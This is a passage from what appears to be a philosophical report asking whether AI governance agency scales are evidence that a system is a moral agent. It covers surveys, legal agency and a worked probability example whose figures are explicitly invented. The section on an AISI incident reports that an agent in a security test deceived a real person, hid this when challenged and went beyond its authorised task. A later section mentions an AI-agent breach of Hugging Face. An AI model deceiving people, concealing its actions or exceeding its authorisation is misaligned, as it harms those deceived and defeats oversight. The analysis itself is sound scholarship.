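This is a good reason not to criticise the scales for ranking a dog above a man. But it leaves the defender with no agreed moral agents to test the scales on, as if she had tried the malaria test only on healthy people. She would need some other support for the link between high scores and moral agency.

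Dung intends his list to cover animals and people too, so the same objection doesn't apply to it. But the dimensions it shares with the governance scales have the same problem. For example, he counts cats as highly autonomous because they learn and acquire new preferences during their lives. Intentionality distinguishes people more than the other dimensions do. Dung's examples of beings that have it are humans and perhaps some intelligent animals.

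#### Capacity and opportunity

A better reply is that the table doesn't separate ability from opportunity. The prisoner is able to run a household and hold down a job, but the prison doesn't let him. If we rated him on what he could do outside prison, he would get A.5 both before and after his release, and the two profiles would no longer conflict.

However, the dog also keeps its A.5 under this correction, so autonomy no longer separates the man from the dog. The correction doesn't help the woman either, because she has lost the capacity to move, not just the opportunity. The defender could plausibly add that only mental capacities matter for moral agency, but efficacy would then no longer count as evidence, since it mostly measures what a being can do to the world around it.

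#### The dimensions that pass

The two remaining dimensions, goal complexity and generality, rank these cases correctly, but that may be because they track intelligence. Dung expects long-term planning to correlate closely with general intelligence in both animals and AI systems. A vocabulary test would also rank adults above toddlers and dogs, even though it doesn't measure moral agency.

Older children are a harder case. Suppose a nine-year-old decides on her own to give her grandmother a surprise party. She divides the task into cake, guests and decorations, and has to balance keeping the secret against getting help from adults. When her mother says "make it nice", she works out what that means. She has arguably reached GC.5, the highest level. If she then lies to a neighbour to get money for balloons, we would tell her off, but we wouldn't hold her responsible as we would an adult.

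Fourie notes that children can hold legal rights and duties but generally can't make contracts or answer for what they do as adults can. A level on a goal-complexity scale doesn't mark the point at which a child becomes answerable.

### What people say about AI systems

People may already link agency with moral agency when they think about machines. If they do, a survey might show how strong the link is. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in the United States online, using a sample that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 1,108 people who finished the survey, 975 passed all the attention checks.

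The survey covered 26 things, 14 of which were AI systems. These included ChatGPT, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, the robot puppy Jennie, and Cicero, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy. The other 12 ranged from a plate and a river to a toddler, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, chosen at random, each with a picture and a two-sentence description.

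Participants then answered two questions about each of four qualities, on a scale from 0 to 100. For agency, they rated how capable the thing was of making plans and working towards goals, and how capable it was of self-control. For moral agency, they rated how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The other questions covered moral patiency and experience, meaning the capacity for pain and pleasure.

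The average agency ratings for AI systems were low, from 21.85 for Jennie to 39.42 for Cicero, compared with 93.72 for an adult human. Their moral agency ratings varied more, from 23.20 for the Roomba to 54.58 for the Tesla. The Tesla's moral agency rating wasn't significantly different from the chimpanzee's, though it was far below an adult human's 94.28.

Higher ratings of agency went with higher ratings of moral agency. After Ladak and colleagues controlled for perceived experience, each extra point of agency went with about 0.42 extra points of moral agency for things that weren't AI systems and about 0.36 for AI systems. The difference is small but statistically significant. Among AI systems, ratings of agency and experience together explained only 11 per cent of the variation in moral agency ratings.

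Cicero scored highest of the AI systems on agency, but its moral agency rating was significantly higher than those of only two others, the Roomba and the chess program AlphaZero. The participants had even read that Cicero uses deceptive strategies, but they may have thought that deceiving an opponent in a game of Diplomacy isn't wrong.

The descriptions also give weak evidence about autonomy. The Roomba was described as cleaning "without human help", yet participants rated it lowest of the AI systems on moral agency. The Tesla was described as driving with human supervision, and they rated it highest. Two products can't establish a pattern, particularly when one is a vacuum cleaner and the other is a car that can kill someone. Ladak and colleagues suggest that this difference in possible harm may partly explain the ratings. If so, participants were partly responding to the stakes, which efficacy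 also measures.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an AI agent. Its scenarios vary only autonomy and keep efficacy, goal complexity and generality the same, so they isolate autonomy more cleanly. But its experiments measure what people think caused an outcome. A storm can cause a vase to break without being a moral agent, so even a large effect of autonomy on those judgements wouldn't be evidence about moral agency.

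Surveys like these are good evidence of how people will react to a product. If drivers think a car deserves some of the blame for a crash, they may blame its manufacturer less than they should. Ladak and colleagues worry about this and advise designers not to make systems in high-stakes settings seem more human than they are.

The ratings are much weaker evidence of whether the car *is* a moral agent. Dung points to research showing that superficial features such as physical appearance strongly influence whether people think an AI system has a mind. Most participants in Ladak and colleagues' survey knew several of the systems only from a picture and two sentences. A participant who said it would be very wrong for a Tesla to harm a person might also have been thinking of the victim, or of Tesla the company. Ladak and colleagues concede that two questions can't fully separate blame for a system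 from blame for its owners or developers, though their additional analysis suggests that this doesn't explain the results.

Expert opinion would have some of the same limits, but a philosopher who judged the Tesla to be a moral agent would at least have to give reasons. We could then check whether those reasons included anything a governance scale measures.

### An agent that deceived without instructions

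The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent in a July 2026 security test tried to deceive a real person to complete its task, and concealed what it had done when challenged, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

If an adult had done this, we would say that he had acted wrongly. A rater could easily give the agent a profile. It worked through many steps without asking for approval, had access to the live internet, and pursued several subgoals, so A.4/E.3/GC.4/G.3 would be a reasonable guess. At least three different explanations of its behaviour fit that profile:

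- *Wrongdoing.* The agent understood that the person was real and that deceiving them would wrong them, and it did so anyway.
- *A mistake about the situation.* The agent took everything for a fictional exercise. An actress might make the same mistake if she improvised a fraud on a shopkeeper because she thought he was in the film. She is a moral agent, but she has an excuse.
- *Malfunction.* The agent had no idea that deception was wrong. Its training had made it good at finding steps that lead to a finished task, and this time some of those steps were lies.

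The four levels depend on facts that are the same in all three explanations. To detect moral agency, a scale would have to give the first and third agents different profiles.

AISI's evidence doesn't settle the matter either. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and describes its findings on this point as mixed. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. A person misled in this way would be partly excused. But in some runs, the agent went beyond the task even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

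In a person, covering one's tracks suggests a guilty conscience. A thief who wipes his fingerprints off a window probably knows that he shouldn't have been there. But an agent might hide what it has done merely because discovery would stop it from finishing. A magpie, for example, can move its food when another bird is watching without feeling guilty.

Experts disagree about how to describe such cases. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares the behaviour to an old problem in machine learning, in which a system finds a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but isn't what its designers wanted. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She worries that saying the agent went rogue hides the human decisions that made the incident possible.

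Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, emphasises that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised when these looked useful. He credits the agents with more initiative than Mitchell does, but what he describes still falls short of wrongdoing. A nurse who breaks into a locked cupboard to get medicine for a dying patient also acts without authorisation, and she may be right to do it. To show that the agent acted wrongly, we would need to know whether it could recognise that it had a reason not to deceive someone. Mitchell and Hobbhahn could agree on all four levels and still not know whether it could.

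Fourie discusses the same incident and also finds that agentic profiles leave open what type of agency a system has. He thinks the law could consider that question separately from morality, as it does for companies, but he classifies similar legal standing for an individual AI system as still controversial. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that agents are "created by humans and they're tasked by humans", and that people therefore have to take responsibility for what the agents do.

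## Deciding how much the scores count as evidence

The four levels could not distinguish wrongdoing from malfunction in the AISI incident, but they might still be weak evidence about whether the agent is a moral agent. Several writers have already connected governance dimensions to ethics, and the weaknesses in those connections show what a more careful argument has to avoid.

### Proxies, an index and a borrowed term

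In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) want to regulate AI agents according to their character, which they divide into rationality, ethical grounding and goal alignment. They use autonomy, decision-making complexity, adaptability and impact potential as measurable proxies for these three parts.

They illustrate decision-making complexity with an AI system that recommends prison sentences, which has to analyse precedents, case details and context. They write that the more complex such work is, the greater the need for transparency and fairness. That seems right, but complex work can make fairness more necessary without being a sign that the system is fair.

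Chaffer and colleagues' example of autonomy is a diagnostic system that works alone in a remote clinic while protecting patients' safety and privacy. Autonomy doesn't provide those protections, since the system could work just as independently and sell the patients' records. Chaffer and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that a disaster-response agent with all four attributes could also coordinate a city's destruction. They add that responsibility ultimately lies with humanity. The proxies make sense as a guide to where people should insist on safeguards, which is all that the four risk tiers Chaffer and colleagues propose require.

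A responsibility index called RI3, intended for areas such as defence and border control, starts from ethics instead. It extends James Moor's ladder of ethical machines. At the bottom are things that merely have ethical effects, such as a watch that makes its owner punctual. Next come machines with built-in moral limits, such as a cash machine that won't pay out more than the account holds. Above them are machines that could identify a conflict of values and reason about it, and at the top are beings with self-awareness, intentionality and free will. RI3 adds three factors and links each to duties under the European Union's AI Act: complexity to risk management, autonomy to human oversight, and predictability to making the system's decisions interpretable and traceable.

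The word "responsibility" changes meaning between Moor's ladder, which concerns what kind of ethical agent a machine is, and the index, which concerns what developers and operators must do to comply with the law. A border-control system with high autonomy and low predictability would trigger the strictest duties, all of which would fall on people.

The reasoning behind RI3 does offer a way to connect the two. On this reasoning, a machine that selects and enforces restrictions without a human has gone from causing effects to writing norms, which would justify calling it a moral agent even if it understands nothing. But the cash machine enforces a rule that the bank wrote, so it isn't the rule's author. Predictability is also an odd measure of moral agency. We can predict very confidently that an honest friend will return a borrowed fifty pounds, but not where a roulette wheel will stop.

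Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works on agentic AI governance and found two main approaches. One describes AI systems by their pursuit of goals. They call the other "moral agency", but they use the term in a different sense from this report. That approach consists mostly of the common law of principal and agent, in which an agent carries out a principal's instructions and owes the principal loyalty.

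Lawyers who take this approach want to know whom the machine acts for. According to Raji and Bashir, the legal scholar Anat Lior would identify the principal by asking who is involved with the AI agent, who supervises it and who can directly control it, so that a court knows whom to hold liable. This is nearly the opposite of asking whether the machine is morally responsible for what it does. A hermit who works for nobody has no principal, but he is still a moral agent. An estate agent who hides a cracked foundation at the seller's request may be perfectly loyal to the seller, but she has wronged the buyer. Someone who read only the phrase "moral agency theory" in the review's conclusion could easily think the literature had found that AI systems are moral agents.

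The confusion is avoidable. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications* reviews robots that use language models and rates their "agenticness" on characteristics such as autonomy and adaptability. It acknowledges that these ratings depend on the reviewers' own interpretation, and it uses a separate framework for ethics, safety and transparency.

### Functionalist arguments for reuse

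A better case for using the scores comes from functionalism. If being a moral agent means working and behaving in certain ways, then ratings of what systems can do are at least the right kind of evidence.

In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) defends a version of this. He opposes the view that machines can't be moral agents because they lack sentience and so can't be wronged. He also argues that requiring inner states runs into the problem of other minds, since nobody can directly observe anyone else's. He thinks machines are already moral agents or very soon will be, and that we may one day face situations for which a machine is morally responsible and no human is, whether or not anyone could punish the machine.

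This argument works best on an account like Floridi and Sanders's, in which moral agency consists entirely of observable features. An autonomy level would then come close to measuring part of what makes something a moral agent. But Floridi and Sanders separated being a moral agent from being responsible. Tollon wants machines to be both, so he needs a further argument for responsibility, which no autonomy level could supply.

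On the other accounts, the problem of other minds has less force. Moral agency may still require a state that nobody can observe directly. We then have to rely on outward signs, and a sign is good evidence only if the state explains it better than anything else does. Remorse is a good explanation of a neighbour's apology, partly because she is built as we are. A language model's apology could instead be explained by the model's training on a great many human apologies. Tollon himself describes people who get angry with a smartphone and realise on reflection that it has malfunctioned, not misbehaved. To count as evidence of moral agency, governance levels need to help us tell malfunction from misbehaviour.

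Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University, makes an argument that fits the governance scales more closely. His abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, says that free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. He argues that some agents built on language models meet all three requirements. His examples are Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. In his view, the only workable way to explain what either does is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

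Martela calls this functional free will and says that it doesn't entail consciousness. He builds on the work of the philosopher Christian List. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List argues that the answer depends on whether we have good explanatory reasons to see a system as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the system's algorithm is deterministic.

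A high profile is relevant evidence here. A system at A.3 and GC.4 breaks goals into ordered steps and does most of its work without direction, so what it does will often be easier to explain by its goals than by its code. But AlphaGo arguably passes the same test, even though it would keep playing while its opponent had a heart attack. The simplest way to predict its next move is to assume that it wants to win, has several moves open to it, and will choose the best.

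In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela calls free will one of the key conditions for moral responsibility but "not a sufficient condition", and he says that AI has no moral compass unless someone programs one into it. The governance scales don't measure whether a system has a moral compass. So even if Martela is right that AI meets the conditions for free will, a high profile on the scales supports only one requirement of moral responsibility.

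Some philosophers would reject that requirement as too easy to meet. Incompatibilists think free will and determinism can't both be true, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some of them hold that a free agent could have acted differently even if every physical fact had been the same. No rating of behaviour could show this about a machine or a person. Keshet thinks the free will that matters for responsibility is the ability to own a commitment, and he denies that language models have it.

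*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* accepts List's conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It distinguishes functional autonomy, strong free will and moral responsibility. On its view, a system with functional autonomy has strong free will only if it can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment. *The Embodied Hijack* similarly credits current language models with the capacity to make things happen and solve problems, but not with moral agency in the core sense, which it describes as accountability and responsiveness to reasons.

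### Persons without feelings

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) set a higher standard than Martela does, taken from the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, someone counts as a full and equal member of society if she has two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, roughly the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person.

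Such a system would probably rate high on generality, since they expect it to need about the general competence of an ordinary human. But their argument gives little support for inferring moral agency from high ratings. They credit today's agents with a degree of self-direction that would have seemed fanciful a few years ago, but they mean only that these agents can choose among actions, adjust their plans and pursue goals without continuous guidance.

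They don't believe current agents have the two powers, and they don't expect later models to develop them spontaneously. Developers would most likely have to build them in on purpose. If that is right, a rise from GC.3 to GC.4 in a model whose developers weren't trying to do this is hardly evidence of personhood. The developers' training plans would be more informative.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require persistence, because Rawls attributes the two powers to people over a complete life. They allow that a copy of a language model running for a few minutes might be sentient, but they find it much less clear that it could be a person. None of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions measures whether an agent that makes a promise today will still exist next month to keep it.

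Like Semler's, this account of moral agency requires moral capacities but not consciousness. It has larger consequences, though, because a person in Rawls's sense can make claims on other people as well as answer to them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively conclude that we would owe artificial persons something, but not the same treatment as humans, because their conditions for continued existence and motives for cooperating would be so different from ours.

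### Putting numbers on a score

If a high score is relevant to moral agency, we can use probability theory to work out how relevant it is, but we have to state our assumptions. The percentages below are invented to show the reasoning. Nobody can measure the real ones at present, because there is no agreed group of machines that are moral agents.

An investigator might estimate that about 50 of 1,000 AI systems of the same kind, or 5 per cent, are moral agents. This starting estimate is her *prior*. She assumes that 90 per cent of the moral agents would rate high on goal complexity, because balancing aims within constraints is plausibly a precondition of moral agency. She assumes that 60 per cent of the other systems would also rate high, because companies want agents that can plan.

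On these assumptions, 45 moral agents and 570 other systems rate high, so about 7 per cent of the 615 systems with a high rating are moral agents. When the investigator learns that a system has a high rating, her estimate of the probability that it is a moral agent should rise from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

A quicker method uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the system is a moral agent divided by the probability of the same evidence if it isn't. For a high rating this is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The investigator's prior odds were 1 to 19, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 19, which is again a probability of about 7 per cent. A ratio of 1 would leave her estimate unchanged.

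The table compares the rating with a test of whether a system responds to moral reasons. In such a test, the investigator might delete the note about Marta's night off or reword the debt-collection emails, then make similar changes in unrelated jobs. The investigator assumes that 80 per cent of moral agents and 10 per cent of other systems would pass.

| Evidence | Share of moral agents | Share of other systems | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 5% |
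|---|---|---|---|---|
| High goal complexity | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| Low goal complexity | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| Passes the moral test | 80% | 10% | 8 | 29.6% |
| Fails the moral test | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 1.2% |

Passing the test is much better evidence of moral agency than a high rating. But a system that passes is still probably not a moral agent, because only 40 of the 135 systems that pass are moral agents.

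That result depends heavily on the assumption that only 10 per cent of the other systems pass. The share could be higher, because a language model may pass by reproducing what it has learned a decent person would do. If it were 40 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and the estimate to just under 10 per cent. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent at all requires evidence about its architecture as well as its behaviour. Such evidence would help here too. An engineer who looked inside the debt-collection agent might find that it refused only because of a filter for the word "bailiffs", and could then discount the refusal.

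#### Choosing what to compare with

The investigator's prior and her comparison have to concern the same collection of systems. Suppose the other 950 systems were mostly toasters and thermostats, and only 1 per cent of them rated high on goal complexity. The likelihood ratio would be 90, and her estimate would jump from 5 to 83 per cent. But that jump would not be legitimate. Hardly anything in such a collection is a moral agent, so she could not have started at 5 per cent.

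The score also becomes weaker evidence as planning becomes more common. Every product in Staufer and colleagues' index already has to break goals into subgoals. If 85 per cent of systems that aren't moral agents rated high, a high rating would raise the investigator's estimate that a system is a moral agent only from 5 to 5.3 per cent.

#### Adding up several scores

The likelihood ratios for the four ratings can be multiplied only if the ratings are independent of each other, both among moral agents and among systems that are not moral agents. If they were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be about 5, which would raise the estimate to 21 per cent. But goal complexity and generality probably both increase with general intelligence, so a system that rates high on one is likely to rate high on the other anyway. Autonomy and efficacy depend partly on permissions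 and tools, so we have no reason to assign them a ratio of 1.5 in the first place.

#### Where philosophers would disagree

People who hold different accounts of moral agency would differ mostly in their priors. Someone convinced by Keshet might start at 0.1 per cent for a language model, and a high goal-complexity rating would raise that to 0.15 per cent. A follower of Floridi and Sanders might start near 90 per cent for any adaptable software agent, and the rating would raise that only slightly. A person's view of what moral agency requires will therefore usually affect her conclusion much more than the score does.

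### When a low score is stronger evidence

In the investigator's example, a low goal-complexity rating cuts the odds of moral agency to a quarter, while a high one raises them by only half. This asymmetry is typical of preconditions such as memory, which nearly every moral agent has but many other things have too.

Let *s* be the share of moral agents that rate high and *f* the smaller share of other systems that do. A high rating multiplies the odds that a system is a moral agent by *s* ÷ *f*, and a low rating multiplies them by (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *f*). The low rating is the stronger evidence exactly when *s*(1 − *s*) is less than *f*(1 − *f*), which happens when *s* is further from one half than *f* is. For goal complexity, *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.09 and *f*(1 − *f*) is 0.24, so the low rating is stronger. For the moral test, the values are 0.16 and 0.09, so passing is stronger evidence than failing.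 Passing multiplies the odds by 8, while failing divides them by 4.5.

A low rating is strong evidence against moral agency only if it shows that the system lacks the precondition. Autonomy levels don't show this. The prisoner in the laundry is rated A.1 because an officer watches him, and a company can lower an agent's level by adding an approval step. Very little independence may be enough for moral agency, so the only level that might count against it is an A.0 that no change of settings could raise.

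Low autonomy could even be weak evidence *for* moral agency. Companies might supervise their most sophisticated systems more closely, as ExxonMobil does when it allows its data-repair system to do less than it can. Suppose that, as a result, 40 per cent of moral agents and 50 per cent of other systems rated high on autonomy. A low rating would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and would raise the estimated probability of moral agency from 5 to about 6 per cent. No one knows whether the real shares are close to these. But as long as deployers set the levels, we can't assume that low autonomy counts against moral agency. If we did, a developer could avoid questions about whether its product is a moral agent by adding an approval button.

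Efficacy has the same weakness, since a paralysed patient can be at E.0 and still be a moral agent.

### What a profile does support

#### How closely to watch a system

The profiles are much better evidence for the decisions they were made to inform. Chai and Railton explain why an overseer can't insist on full control. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and it has to avoid a collision faster than it could consult anyone. But every decision people hand over reduces their control and creates new risks. A profile helps an overseer see how much they have handed over and what might have to replace the lost control, such as speed limits, a restricted area or a remote operator who can stop the car.

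*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes to regulate agency directly. It measures how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals, using representation engineering, which reads and adjusts patterns of activity inside a model. Regulators could then require tests, set lower limits on agency for some uses than for others, and impose a ceiling to prevent risks to society as a whole. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency, as they do for fast cars, without deciding whether the systems deserve blame.

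A system that never reconsiders its preferences would score higher on these measures than one that changes its mind when it learns it is hurting someone. That ranking makes sense for assessing risk, since a rigid system is harder to stop, but the system that changes its mind shows more evidence of moral agency.

#### Which systems to investigate first

High stakes make it more urgent to find out whether a system is a moral agent, but they don't make the system more likely to be one, as the dam program showed. Investigators can therefore use profiles to decide which systems to examine. Suppose a city can afford to investigate only one of two AI systems. One sorts holiday photographs for the tourist office, and the other decides which families get emergency housing. The investigators give each a 5 per cent chance of being a moral agent. They should choose the housing system, because a mistake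 about who can answer for its decisions would matter far more.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recommend that researchers track AI systems' progress towards the two moral powers, alongside existing research on AI welfare. A profile could help researchers decide where to look, but the evidence would have to come from their own tests.

#### Whether to grant legal agency

A profile might also be relevant to a system's legal position. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights or duties, from legal agency, the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. A newborn has legal personhood but not legal agency, so it can't sign a lease. Moral agency differs from both because it concerns an agent's inner motivation.

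Fourie classifies agency in three ways: it can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. That gives eight combinations:

| Kind of agency | Example | Fourie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who breaks a promise | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that sues a supplier | Conventional |
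| Collective, moral, human | A nation that bears guilt for wartime atrocities | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A company with moral obligations of its own | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal or AI system with legal standing | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system that can be a moral agent | Controversial |

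A corporation's legal agency does not settle whether it is a moral agent. Courts can hear a case against a corporation without deciding that question, on which philosophers disagree. Peter French argued that a corporation's rules for making decisions combine the acts of many employees into a decision of its own, so that it is an agent itself. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always begin with the members, and that a corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because the law or some group has decided to treat it that way.

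Fourie suggests that we might consider legal agency for an AI system whose behaviour is persistent, autonomous and hard to detect, when nobody can adequately attribute that behaviour to a particular human decision. High autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity would help identify such systems, but whether to grant them legal agency also depends on what doing so would achieve. A court can make a company pay compensation because the company owns things. If a housing program owned nothing, a family it had wrongly turned away would gain little from suing it. Fourie accepts that lawmakers would still have to work out what duties and rights such systems should have, and how to hold them accountable.

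Legal scholars disagree about what legal status AI agents should have. According to Raji and Bashir's review, Hughes and colleagues favour limited legal personhood, so that agentic AI could make contracts and take legal responsibility. Lior instead thinks the developer should be liable for damage the AI causes. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a middle course, in which AI agents have legal duties and refuse illegal instructions without becoming legal persons. An agent could meet those requirements by reliably obeying the law, even if it did not understand why the law was right.

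Fourie insists that legal agency should be an additional layer of accountability and not a substitute for the responsibility of developers, owners or deployers.

### Whether more agency shifts responsibility

Chan and colleagues claim that calling a system agentic doesn't shift responsibility from humans to the system. We can test this with a hypothetical hospital that uses a program to order medicines. The supplier's brochure first calls the program software, then calls it an AI agent, though the program hasn't changed. If the program then orders the wrong insulin, the supplier and the hospital are as much to blame as they would have been under the old brochure, so the claim holds in this case.

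Next, suppose the hospital removes the pharmacist who used to check each order. The program's impact is now more direct, so it does have more agency on Chan and colleagues' list. Some responsibility shifts too, but it moves from the pharmacist to the manager who removed her, because the pharmacist isn't to blame for missing an error she never saw.

Now suppose that the program is a responsible moral agent. Aalto University summarises Martela's view as being that responsibility "may move" from the developer to the AI agent, as if one could gain it only when the other lost it, but blaming one party doesn't usually excuse the other. If a nightclub hires a doorman with several convictions for assault and he breaks a customer's nose, he is fully to blame for the assault, and the manager is to blame for hiring him. But a manager who checked references carefully may not be to blame at all for a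 crime that nobody could have foreseen. So a program that was a responsible moral agent might sometimes be the only one to blame. Chan and colleagues' claim holds for the label and for the characteristics on their list, but not for every possible case of moral agency.

Tollon predicts that a machine may be responsible where no human is. The two parts of this prediction need separate evidence, because finding that no human is to blame doesn't show that the machine is. When a storm breaks a vase, for example, no human is to blame, but the storm isn't either.

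The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why it matters to distinguish such claims. Fourie writes that the unauthorised actions in incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic have not been ascribed to any particular agent, either the companies or their developers. But the newsletter AI Frontiers reports that the AI agents behind the Hugging Face breach could eventually be traced to OpenAI. These statements are compatible because tracing the AI agents shows who was running them, while blame also depends on what those people could have foreseen and prevented.

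AI Frontiers warns that people harmed by untraceable agents would have no recourse, and it proposes agent IDs that link each agent to a responsible legal person. A cyclist hit by a driver who is never found has a similar problem. She needs better number plates and more cameras, and blaming the car wouldn't help her.

Chan and colleagues' claim is less secure as a prediction of how people will react, because Ladak and colleagues' participants gave a Tesla some moral responsibility. A company that publishes an agentic profile could make its customers less likely to blame the product if it also listed the people responsible for what the product does next to the levels.
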